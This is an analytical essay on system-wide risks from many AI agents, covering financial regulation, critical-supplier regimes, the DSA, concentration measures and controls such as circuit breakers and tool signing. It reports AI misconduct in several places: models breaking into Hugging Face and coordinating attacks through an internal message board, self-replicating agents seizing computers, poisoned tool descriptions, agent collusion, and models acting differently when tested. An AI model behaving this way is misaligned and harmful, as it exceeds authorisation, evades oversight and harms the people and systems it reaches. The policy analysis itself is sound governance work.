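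The main international body for finance is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which was set up after the 2008 crisis and coordinates financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes ecosystem-level harms. It warns that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure can make institutions behave alike and worsen a market crisis. AI agents may also collude, or "interact in unanticipated ways" that create new risks even without collusion. The FSB adds that supervising agents in real time becomes impractical as firms use more of them.

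It found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. It describes a more modest use at one large bank, where an agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to block them, which staff must approve. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in six months. Even so, agents are spreading fast. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were already adopting them.

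The FSB was created to look at the whole financial system, but its advice on these risks has so far been mainly for individual institutions. It offers them a menu of 12 practices. Boards should decide how much AI risk to accept, assign responsibility for each use, test and monitor systems, arrange human oversight and manage their dependence on suppliers. Highly connected institutions may need stronger measures. These practices are sensible, but a fund that adopted all 12 would still not know how many other funds' agents were about to sell the same bond.

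The practices are also voluntary. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB called in October for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the released guidance still has 12 practices. GFMA (2026), an association of large financial firms, had lobbied to keep the guidance flexible, asking the FSB not to let its examples turn into prescriptive rules. The practices may gain some force anyway, because supervisors could use them to judge whether firms meet their existing duties, as Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* suggests.

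Central banks can already test how firms react to each other, collect data from them and order changes, and they started studying agents before many firms let agents trade. The evidence above therefore doesn't prove that financial regulation has failed to reach agents. Still, supporters of existing law can't easily cite central banks as evidence that it is sufficient.

### Suppliers that many banks depend on

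A bank can manage its own suppliers, but it cannot see how many other banks would also be disrupted if one of those suppliers failed. The EU and the UK have given financial regulators direct oversight of the most important technology suppliers.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and give it to the authorities. By combining the registers, authorities can see which suppliers many firms rely on for important functions, and how hard each would be to replace. An employer or a wealth manager worried about monoculture lacks this information.

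European authorities used the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act to designate 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft among them. The authorities can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. They cannot directly force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to stop using its services.

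The British version took effect on 1 January 2025 but covered no companies for its first eighteen months. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted several British banks. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", as The Star reported. The Treasury announced the first four designations in July, for the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. The reason regulators gave, in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), was that a failure at one of these companies could affect many firms or markets at the same time, which is close to the definition of an ecosystem-level harm.

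Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. These resemble the broad principles banks already follow, such as managing risks well and being open with regulators. More designations will probably follow, since Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme.

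Both regimes are too new for anyone to say whether they prevent failures. Their design suits outages much better than errors that many firms share. Regulators can ask whether Microsoft's cloud would survive a fire or a cyberattack, but a model running on that cloud could give a thousand lenders the same wrong assessment of a borrower without any outage. Neither the first EU list nor the British one includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, although some of the listed cloud companies also supply them. CrowdStrike is on neither list. Even if it were, the rules protect the financial sector, so the hospitals that cancelled appointments would have benefited only indirectly.

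### Very large platforms

Outside finance, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to regulating effects on a whole system. The very large platforms and search engines it covers must repeat their systemic-risk assessments at least once a year, and before launching features likely to affect those risks strongly. The DSA uses the phrase for harm to society rather than financial collapse. Hacker and colleagues set out its four categories:

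- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to children and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, including gender-based violence

A platform must consider how its recommendation algorithms and other design choices contribute to these risks, and whether people use automated accounts to exploit the service. It must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit every year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

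Hacker and colleagues think the DSA handles systemic risk better than the later AI Act. Under the DSA, a platform keeps its duties when a more advanced rival appears, and a risk need not affect the market to count. The DSA would cover a swarm of agents spreading a false claim about an election on a large social network, even if each agent posted only a few times and ran on a modest model. The network's owner can see all the accounts at once and has a duty to look for such risks.

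The EU's Digital Services Act has had at least one quick success. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and by August the company had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, a poor archive of advertisements and blocking researchers' access to data. These failures make risks harder to study, but X was not fined for failing to assess or reduce them.

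The Grok images exposed a difficulty in regulating AI built into platforms. Under a recital in the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties if the platform follows the DSA, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the platform studies the model and the platform together. A platform that assessed only the chatbot would miss how the network spreads its images. It would also miss how easily the chatbot makes them if it treated the chatbot as just another feature.

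The DSA covers less than the phrase "systemic risk" suggests. Each platform examines only its own service, so two platforms may both miss a harm that passes between them. National regulators publish a joint yearly report on the most common risks, but it mainly collects what platforms have found separately. The law also counts only people and companies as users. Moltbook had so few human owners that it would presumably have been far below the threshold of 45 million users, however many agents joined.

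### What falls between the regimes

Britain relies largely on existing sector regulators to govern AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) finds sector-specific responses suitable for some of the problems that agents cause, but suggests the government may want a single legal framework for accountability and liability across sectors. It also warns that widespread use of agents could create problems for existing regulators even when no individual agent does anything harmful. The table shows what protection, if any, the main regimes offer against the three kinds of harm described earlier.

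| Regime | Where it applies | Many users of one model | Cascades | Bad results from well-behaved agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroprudential regulation | Mainly banks, with some powers over funds and markets | Studies herding, but bank scores ignore shared models | Capital buffers, stress tests, emergency support | Can address sell-offs |
| Trading halts | Exchanges | Limit the damage | Pause spread through prices | Pause sell-offs |
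| Critical-supplier rules | Finance in the EU and UK | Outages at designated suppliers | Failures that start at those suppliers | No |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms in the EU | Only within a platform | Spread of harmful content within a platform | Partly, within a platform |
| Competition law | Nearly all markets | Shared pricing software, in some cases | No | High prices, usually only with an agreement |
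| General resilience | Anywhere | Outages | Faster recovery | Little |

Other laws cover financial sell-offs best, but still incompletely. Most corporate bonds trade directly between dealers and investors, so no exchange could halt all sales of the bond in the earlier example. Some of the sellers may be individuals who trade their own savings through agents running on a downloaded model. These individuals are not financial firms and have no board to adopt the FSB's practices. Regulators would still supervise the individuals' brokers and the market, so they could see the trades but might not learn that one model was behind them.

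Hiring has almost no equivalent to the system-wide oversight in finance. Discrimination law applies to each employer separately, and no authority is responsible for tracking how often the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. An employment regulator could combine employers' data, as financial authorities combine DORA registers. Supporters of existing law would say this requires one amendment to employment law rather than a framework for all AI ecosystems, and for hiring alone they may well be right.

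That reply is less convincing when a harm crosses from one sector to another, as in the valve maker's case. Financial supervisors could examine the banks that refused to renew its loans, but would find that the banks had made reasonable decisions based on a poor credit score. The loans would also be too small to concern a central bank. The industry database that spread the false claim is neither a very large platform nor a critical supplier to finance, and the buyers who cancelled their orders broke no competition law.

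## What would have to be measured

Anyone trying to foresee the valve maker's trouble would have needed to know which agents read the industry database, how many buyers cancelled in the same week, and which banks relied on the credit score. Each of these facts was in a different company's records. An additional framework would first have to bring such facts together.

Financial regulators have made the most progress, but it is limited. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most of the authorities collected data on how firms use AI, but fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Few looked at whether AI makes firms trade alike. The Board found that direct measures of how AI models interact were "not currently available".

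| What to collect | Who has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Which products use which models, clouds and tools | Deployers and their suppliers | How many organisations one failure would reach |
| Each supplier's share of a given use | Deployers and model providers | Concentration |
| Different models' answers to the same test cases | Anyone who can run the models | Whether different suppliers fail together |
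| Which agents contact each other or read the same sources | Platforms, marketplaces and payment services | Whether a fault would die out or spread |
| How many agents are active, and how many are doing the same thing | Model providers and platforms | Herding and rapid growth |
| How groups of agents behave as they get larger | Test laboratories | Tipping points |

### Mapping dependencies

A dependency map records what each AI product is built on. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) presented an early one, developed mainly at Stanford. Each point was a dataset, model or application, and each link meant that one was needed to build another. In March 2023 the map had 262 points from 63 organisations, joined by 356 links.

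Even this small map showed hubs, such as the Pile, a collection of text that Meta, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and others had used to train models. It also showed indirect dependence. Microsoft Word's assistant, Copilot, ran on GPT-4, so a fault in GPT-4 could reach people who thought they were only using a word processor. But contributors had to enter everything by hand, and companies disclosed little. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as GPT-4's training data.

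A successor, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), automates the work. It starts with 36 model providers and searches the web for news about each, month by month. A language model then extracts every business relationship that an article mentions. After cleaning, more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026 produced a map of 4,520 organisations. The researchers tried to verify 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full, found one error, and could not check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

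The newer map also shows why a list of direct suppliers is not enough. One entry records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. ByteDance's own list of direct suppliers might have named only Microsoft.

This map shows links between organisations, so it cannot show which product uses which version of a model. It also misses private deals, and a hospital is unlikely to issue a press release about the model its triage tool uses. About 80% of the links recorded in a given month are each based on a single document.

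A regulator would therefore have to ask deployers directly what they depend on, as European financial authorities do with their registers of technology contracts. A useful entry would include the task, the underlying model and its version, the cloud service, the main tools, and how long the organisation could manage without each. The regulator could then count the hospitals or banks that would have to stop an important service if a given model became unavailable.

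The questions would need careful wording. The Financial Stability Board found that when firms buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a third party's model and others as their own. If half the users of a popular model reported it as their own, the map would show only half its real reach.

Outages offer a check on what firms report. The Board cites research that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. If a market behaves differently when one service is down, many of its traders probably depend on that service, even if the registers don't show it.

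### The effective number of suppliers

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Suppose five suppliers provide the models behind banks' lending decisions, with shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The index is:

0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.32

A monopoly scores 1, and *n* equal suppliers score 1/*n*. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers. Here that number is 3.1, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three equal suppliers.

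*Beyond species-area curves* (2026) points out that ecologists use the same sum to measure how varied a habitat is. It gives the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same species or, for the banks, that two randomly chosen lending decisions came from the same supplier's model.

Another index from ecology, based on logarithms, gives rare species more weight. With this index, the effective number of suppliers in the example is 3.9. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) applies it to groups of language models but gives every model equal weight, which reduces the index to a simple count. By that method, the banks have five suppliers. A regulator should therefore choose one index before comparing markets.

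Cen and colleagues calculate an effective number of 27.6 for companies linked by AI models, and 18.4 for those linked by chips and computing. These numbers are based on publicly reported relationships rather than sales, and the researchers expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration than these figures suggest. A British survey cited by the Financial Stability Board asked financial firms to name their main model providers. The top three accounted for 44% of the providers named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

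The index has a more basic weakness, which is that it treats different suppliers' models as independent. Suppose that decisions based on the same model share the same error, and that errors from different suppliers' models have correlation *r*. If *H* is the index, the variance of the average error, as a fraction of the variance for a single decision, is:

H + r(1 − H)

With independent suppliers, *r* is 0 and the effective number is still 3.1. But if the lending models' errors were as correlated as the forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, where *r* was 0.77, the result would be 0.84, and the five suppliers would protect the banks about as well as 1.2 independent ones.

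Market shares still matter for faults that affect only one supplier, such as a bad update. A regulator would want to know both market shares and the correlation between different models' mistakes. The correlation is probably easier to get, because the regulator can give the leading models the same few thousand invented loan applications and compare their mistakes without seeing any bank's records.

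### Following the interactions

Agents that run on unrelated models can still affect each other. De Domenico (2026), in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, argues that understanding how agents interact will be as important as improving what each can do alone. An interaction graph maps these contacts by linking two agents if one sends the other a message, pays it or buys from it. The graph should also include the databases and prices that many agents read, because the false claim that the valve maker was insolvent spread through both.

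With such a graph, a regulator could better estimate *R*, the average number of further systems to which each faulty system passes its fault. The earlier calculation uses the average number of contacts, so it can be badly wrong when a few systems have far more contacts than the rest.

Suppose 900 agents have two contacts each, 100 have 20 each, and the chance of passing a fault to a contact is 0.2. Faults travel along links, and more than half of all links lead to one of the well-connected agents. If contacts are otherwise random, an agent that has just received the fault has 10.5 other contacts on average, so *R* is 2.1 and the fault can spread widely. Calculating *R* from the average of 3.8 contacts per agent would give 0.76, which wrongly implies that the fault should die out.

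The calculation needs only the average number of contacts per agent and the average of the squared number of contacts. A marketplace could work out both from its own logs and report them without naming anybody. Agents that use several marketplaces would be miscounted, because an agent with 10 contacts in each of two marketplaces would look like two moderately connected agents instead of one with 20 contacts.

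Population-level monitoring is simpler, since it only counts what agents are doing at a given moment. In the earlier case of three developers whose customers' agents were all selling the same bond, each developer could send a supervisor its count every minute, and the supervisor could add up the counts. The supervisor would still miss agents running on private computers, and would need to know the tipping point in advance.

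*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, lists monitoring groups of deployed agents among its priorities. The aim is to detect and stop coordinated misuse, such as a cyberattack by many agents. Lawful agents that all sell the same bond are harder to detect, because no single sale looks suspicious.

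### An indicator from ecology

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offers some precedent. Its simulated predators and prey learned from experience, and their numbers rose and fell as a standard biological model predicts. But the researchers had built the predators and prey into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence that real AI agents follow ecological laws.

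Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out one indicator in detail, the size at which a group of agents begins to grow by itself. They are worried about agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. A rule for individual agents should forbid that, but the same calculation applies to any group that recruits new members by working together.

Suppose a group has *N* agents. In each period it makes one joint attempt to add members, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds *κN* agents, and the group loses *μN* agents in every period because someone shuts them down or their budgets run out. The expected change is:

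N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

The group grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*. If a success adds half as many agents as the group already has (*κ* = 0.5), and a tenth of the agents disappear each period (*μ* = 0.1), the group needs a success rate above 20% to grow.

When agents work separately, their success rate does not depend on how many there are, so a group of ten and a group of ten thousand either both grow or both shrink. When agents cooperate, their success rate can rise with the size of the group. Suppose ten agents succeed 5% of the time, and each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by about 7%. The success rate is then 11% for 20 agents, 17% for 40 and 23% for 80. If a group needs a 20% success rate to grow, it needs about 56 agents, so a group of 50 would shrink and a group of 60 would grow, even though the individual agents are identical. Ecologists call this kind of threshold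 a strong Allee effect.

To use this indicator, a regulator would need to know the number of active agents, the rate at which they disappear, how many agents each success adds, and the success rate at several group sizes. Monitoring could supply the first two, but the last two would have to come mainly from tests.

The result depends heavily on the outcome of those tests. If each doubling cut the failure rate by half as much, the critical size would be about 310 agents instead of 56. At a group size of 20, the success rates in the two cases differ only slightly, 11% against 8%, and telling them apart would take several hundred trials. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not offer it for precise predictions. The model also assumes that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones, which seems doubtful.

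### Testing agents in groups

Crawley and Tanaka recommend running larger and larger groups of agents in a controlled environment and measuring what changes. Tests of a few agents may not reveal much about how companies already use them. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they set up a message board inside the company's own systems, where they shared security weaknesses and coordinated attacks.

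*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. In a prediction market, participants bet on whether events will happen, and the price serves as a combined forecast. The researchers gave 50 questions to a simulated market of ten agents that ran on the same model. The researchers also tried nine mixes of honest agents and agents told to bet against the truth.

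The ten honest agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be right or wrong together. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the nine extra agents did not clearly make the forecasts worse, but they brought no visible benefit. In separate tests, ten copies of a model were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent forecasters, depending on the model family.

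The result should apply when many customers ask one model the same question. It is a weaker guide to a real prediction market, where people and different models also take part and some have information that others lack.

Whether a test carries over depends partly on the mechanism. In the bond example, the price falls in proportion to the number of agents selling, so a tester could work out the tipping point from trials with 50 and 100 agents. Pricing agents are harder to predict because their behavior depends on which other agents are in the market. Twenty popular agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and every update to one of them makes some old results unreliable.

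A shared sandbox, or test environment open to several companies, would at least let rivals test their agents together before real customers use them. It could also improve on the Bank of England's system-wide stress test, in which firms say what they would do in a crisis. Firms could instead connect their agents to the sandbox, and the supervisor could run the same simulated crash a thousand times with small changes. Reid and colleagues list the lack of methods for evaluating several agents together among the gaps that hold back better controls.

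Agents may also behave differently in a sandbox than they do after release. Casper and Mindermann call for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. One partial remedy is to record predictions based on the sandbox tests and compare them with monitoring data after release. If the predictions are repeatedly wrong, the supervisor should stop relying on them.

### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

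A bank's choice of model and a fund's selling rule are trade secrets, and companies will resist handing them over. But a regulator can use such data without publishing it. According to the Financial Stability Board, nearly half of the supervisors that collect data on AI release none of it, and the rest publish only combined results. Some measures need only encrypted totals, as in Kohli's method for comparing platforms' trades. Secrecy is a better argument against publishing a detailed map, because attackers could use the map to choose which supplier to target.

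The privacy objection is strongest for interaction graphs, which raise the same problem as agent identifiers. Marketplaces could report totals instead, but correcting the totals for agents that use several marketplaces requires a way to recognise the same agent in each. A regulator could accept the error for personal assistants and require linked records only from companies' agents.

Firms may also learn to satisfy an indicator without reducing the risk. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies rearrange their systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, for example by splitting them into modules or spreading them across countries. The paper's data come from engineering students, so the claim about AI companies rests partly on analogy. But a firm could game the concentration index. If one supplier sold the same model through four equal resellers, the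 index would fall from 1 to 0.25 and the effective number of suppliers would rise from one to four, with no change in the risk. ByteDance's indirect use of OpenAI's models shows that such arrangements already exist for ordinary commercial reasons.

A regulator can trace every product back to its underlying model, so that firms can't hide their reliance on the same one. Paz also recommends simulating how firms would respond to a rule before adopting it. Measuring outcomes helps too, because firms can rearrange a list of suppliers more easily than they can disguise the same mistake in a thousand loan decisions.

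### How much is too much

The hardest objection is that nobody has agreed on what level of these indicators is dangerous. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, but that threshold is meant for judging whether a merger would harm competition, not for deciding how many banks can safely share a model.

Researchers who study shared errors disagree even about the baseline, which is how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any finding of too much agreement depends on this baseline. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions. If their errors were independent and every question were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong 58% of the time. But if half the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45%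 of the time, two unrelated models would reach 70.5%. A tester who expected 58% might then conclude that the models are too alike.

A regulator concerned with hiring could avoid this dispute by first measuring how many people are rejected everywhere and then deciding how many is too many, which is as much a political decision as a scientific one.

Other harms have a natural danger line, such as an *R* of 1 for a spreading fault or two hundred agents for the bond sell-off. For these harms, the main problem is uncertainty. If *R* is estimated at 0.9, give or take 0.2, the supervisor does not know which side of the line the system is on. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats deep uncertainty of this kind as a central challenge for AI governance and proposes principles for setting the thresholds at which regulators should step in. A cautious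 supervisor might act when the estimate reaches 0.8, but would then sometimes restrict agents that were causing no harm.

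## What would have to be controlled

If the supervisor estimates *R* at 0.8 and decides to act, it could lower either the number of contacts between systems or the chance that a fault passes along each one. Rules for single components mostly reduce that chance. The controls below instead act on the connections and shared conditions: which tools agents have in common, how fast they can act, and how many depend on the same supplier.

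| Control | Trigger | Who would apply it | What it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, vetting and revoking tools | A new release or a reported fault | Tool publishers and registries | Cascades through shared tools | Slower releases, dependence on the registry |
| Exposure limits and quotas | An agent reaches its cap | Deployers, marketplaces | Large losses, overuse of shared resources | Lost business |
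| Delays | Any covered transaction | Marketplaces | Rushes and price swings | Slower trade |
| Circuit breakers | A sharp fall or a burst of activity | Exchanges, marketplaces | Sell-offs | Blocked trades, possible panic before the halt |
| Diversity rules | One model's share gets too large | Sector regulators | Shared errors | Some users get weaker models |
| Fallback rules | A supplier fails | Deployers, checked by regulators | Outages | Spare capacity |
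| Critical-supplier duties | Many organisations depend on one supplier | Regulators | Faults that start at that supplier | Compliance costs, slower updates |
| Public sanctions | Evidence of a banned pattern | An authority or marketplace | Collusion | Fines for harmless conduct |

### Shared tools and protocols

Agents can find tools, such as currency converters or product comparison services, in registries, which are directories where people publish them. A malicious tool can carry hidden instructions to every agent that uses it. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions were highly effective against language-model agents. Agents are also writing more of the tools. British government researchers found that signs of AI authorship on servers using one popular protocol rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

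A publisher can sign a tool with a cryptographic key, and an agent can check the signature before using the tool. A valid signature confirms who published the tool and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't confirm that the tool works. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, came from CrowdStrike itself. Registries therefore also need to vet tools before listing them and revoke the ones that turn out to be harmful.

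A revocation works only as fast as agents learn about it. Suppose 10,000 agents use a tool, and each checks the registry once a day at a random time. An hour after the registry revokes the tool, about 9,600 agents are still using it. If agents had to check before every use, they would all stop at once, but a registry outage would also stop all 10,000 agents, even if nothing was wrong with them. Letting agents continue during an outage avoids this problem but gives attackers a reason to knock the registry offline. One compromise is to let agents keep reading and searching during an outage but block payments.

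Protocol standards deal with misunderstandings between agents. If a seller's agent uses "delivery" to mean that the goods have left the warehouse and a buyer's agent takes it to mean that they have arrived, the two can agree on a date and still end up in a dispute. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary and a step in which both agents confirm the terms before they commit. They also warn that large vendors may adopt incompatible standards.

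Most of the evidence for these measures shows that the threat is real, but the attack experiments don't tell us how much harm signing or vetting would prevent in a large open registry.

### Limits on exposure and speed

An exposure limit caps what an agent can spend or do, for example by allowing it to commit no more than €5,000 to a company it has never dealt with. A deployer can set such a limit on its own. The limit reduces the deployer's loss from a false claim or a dishonest partner, but does little to stop the same problem from reaching others.

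Shared resources need a limit that covers everyone. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which language-model agents shared a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, they usually depleted it quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A company that restrains its own agents leaves more for its competitors. If a fishery can replace 1,000 tonnes a year and 100 agents use it, a quota of 10 tonnes each would preserve it. But an owner who registered 50 agents would get 50 quotas, so quotas depend on identifying agents reliably.

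Delays address a different problem. Reid and colleagues give the example of consumers' agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer or energy company at the same moment. Suppose two energy companies have 500 customers each and charge 50 cents a unit. A company's price rises by 1 cent for every 100 customers it gains and falls by 1 cent for every 100 it loses. One company then cuts its price to 49 cents. If all the agents react at once, that company gets all 1,000 customers and its price rises to 54 cents, while its rival's falls to 45. Everyone then switches to the rival, whose price rises to 55, and the cycle continues.

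Now suppose that only a tenth of the agents compare prices each day. On the first day, 50 customers move to the cheaper company. Both prices are then 49.5 cents, and nobody has a reason to switch again. The delay costs some customers about half a cent for a day. In other markets a delay could do much more harm, for example if a hospital's agent urgently needs to buy medicine.

The best numbers on slowing agents down come from Kohli's simulation of AI-managed wealth, in which spreading out trades and varying clients' risk checks reduced the worst market falls. There is more experience in real markets with stopping trading altogether than with slowing it.

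### Whether circuit breakers calm a panic

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices fall by a set amount. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that American regulators and stock exchanges agreed to introduce circuit breakers after the October 1987 crash. A halt gives brokers time to contact their clients and get new instructions or more money.

Trading halts seem most useful when prices fall because of a temporary mistake. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash fits this pattern. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which erroneous orders pushed prices down. Halting trade and banning trades below a set price worked about equally well when both rules had the same thresholds and time settings. But according to the paper, real prices often fall for other reasons.

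A halt can also speed up the fall that triggers it. Suppose a market halts after a 10% fall, and some investors plan to sell if prices drop by 12%. They might not be able to sell at that point, so they sell at 9%, and their sales push the market towards the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a halt. In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and trading data support this prediction. A halt blocks useful trades as well as foolish ones. Whether it helps or harms investors overall therefore depends on how much of the trading is irrational speculation, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

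*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the trading halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the Chinese market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits on prices was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the level that would halt all trading.

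Other evidence is more favourable. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on share prices had a calming effect, though it describes earlier findings as controversial. The trigger's design may also matter. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility had a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

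AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can calculate how close a halt is and act on it within moments. They could also make halts more necessary, since people can't intervene that quickly. However, many agents will trade outside exchanges. Reid and colleagues note that when a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator that tried would have.

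### Diversity and fallback rules

A diversity rule might apply when one model is used for more than, say, 40% of lending or hiring decisions in a country. A regulator could then cap that share, or require large users to hold extra capital or do extra checks. The aim is to prevent many organisations from making the same mistake.

The drawback is that some organisations have to use a worse model. Suppose the best hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants and the next best rejects 20%. If two employers both use the best one, both reject the same 10%. If one employer switches, and the weaker model rejects half of the good applicants the better one rejects, only 5% are rejected by both. But the average error rate across the two employers rises from 10% to 15%. If the weaker model rejects all of the good applicants the better one rejects, the switch adds mistakes without reducing the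 share rejected by both.

Because different companies' models make so many of the same errors, a cap on market share could easily end up close to the second case. A regulator should test whether the alternatives make different errors before it forces anyone to use them. A cap would also do little about sell-offs caused by risk checks, as in Kohli's simulation.

Fallback rules affect everyday decisions less. They require an organisation to have another way to work when its main model fails, such as a second supplier, simpler software or trained staff. But plans that look sound individually can fail when several organisations use them at once. Suppose ten hospitals each send 100 requests a minute to one model and name the same second model as their backup. The second model can handle only 300 more requests a minute. If the first model fails, the second receives 1,000 more a minute, enough to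 overload it and disrupt service for its existing customers. A regulator would have to compare the hospitals' plans to notice this risk.

### Duties for AI suppliers that many others depend on

The EU and British rules for critical technology suppliers could in principle extend to AI developers. Whether they covered a developer would depend on how many important services would stop or go wrong if it failed. Regulators could estimate that number from dependency registers.

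Some duties would be based on ordinary software practice. A supplier could release each update to a small share of customers first, keep the previous version available, and warn customers before changing how a model behaves. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to only 1% of the affected computers for the first two hours, and had noticed the fault just as quickly, about 85,000 devices would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

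Staged releases work less well for models because many model faults are hard to see. Suppose an update raises a lending model's rate of wrongful rejections from 5% to 6%. A lender would need about 8,000 decisions from each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also need to know which rejections were wrong, and it may never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The supplier could run both versions on the same test cases before release, which would at least show how many decisions had changed.

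Large suppliers can afford these duties more easily than small ones, so a badly designed rule could leave even more organisations dependent on the largest suppliers. Slower updates also delay security fixes, so a supplier would need an emergency process for releasing them.

### How separate an agent economy should be

Some researchers want to design the markets in which agents meet, instead of adding controls to existing ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a "sandbox economy" of linked digital markets where agents trade. They ask whether people design such an economy deliberately or let it grow by itself, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily events inside it can affect the human economy. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless the current course changes.

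A barrier could keep a crash among AI agents from spreading to the wider economy. One option is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. But Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy "would be useless", because agents create value by buying real goods and serving real people.

Suppose trade across the barrier is worth €1 million a day, and each year there is a 10% chance that a crash among agents spreads and causes €200 million of damage. Stopping all trade would prevent an average of €20 million of damage a year but forfeit €365 million of gains. The ban would pay for itself only if a crash caused more than €3.65 billion of damage. Limits on certain large or fast transactions could be worthwhile at a much lower risk. But controls on currency exchange could have their own magnet effect if owners rushed to convert their agents' money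 before a limit applied.

No single company or agency can decide how permeable the agent economy is. A company that sent all its agents' trades through a slow, supervised channel would lose business to competitors that didn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat permeability as a collective action problem. They recommend starting with supervised pilots on a limited task, such as managing a university campus's energy supply.

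### Auctions, fees and layers of protection

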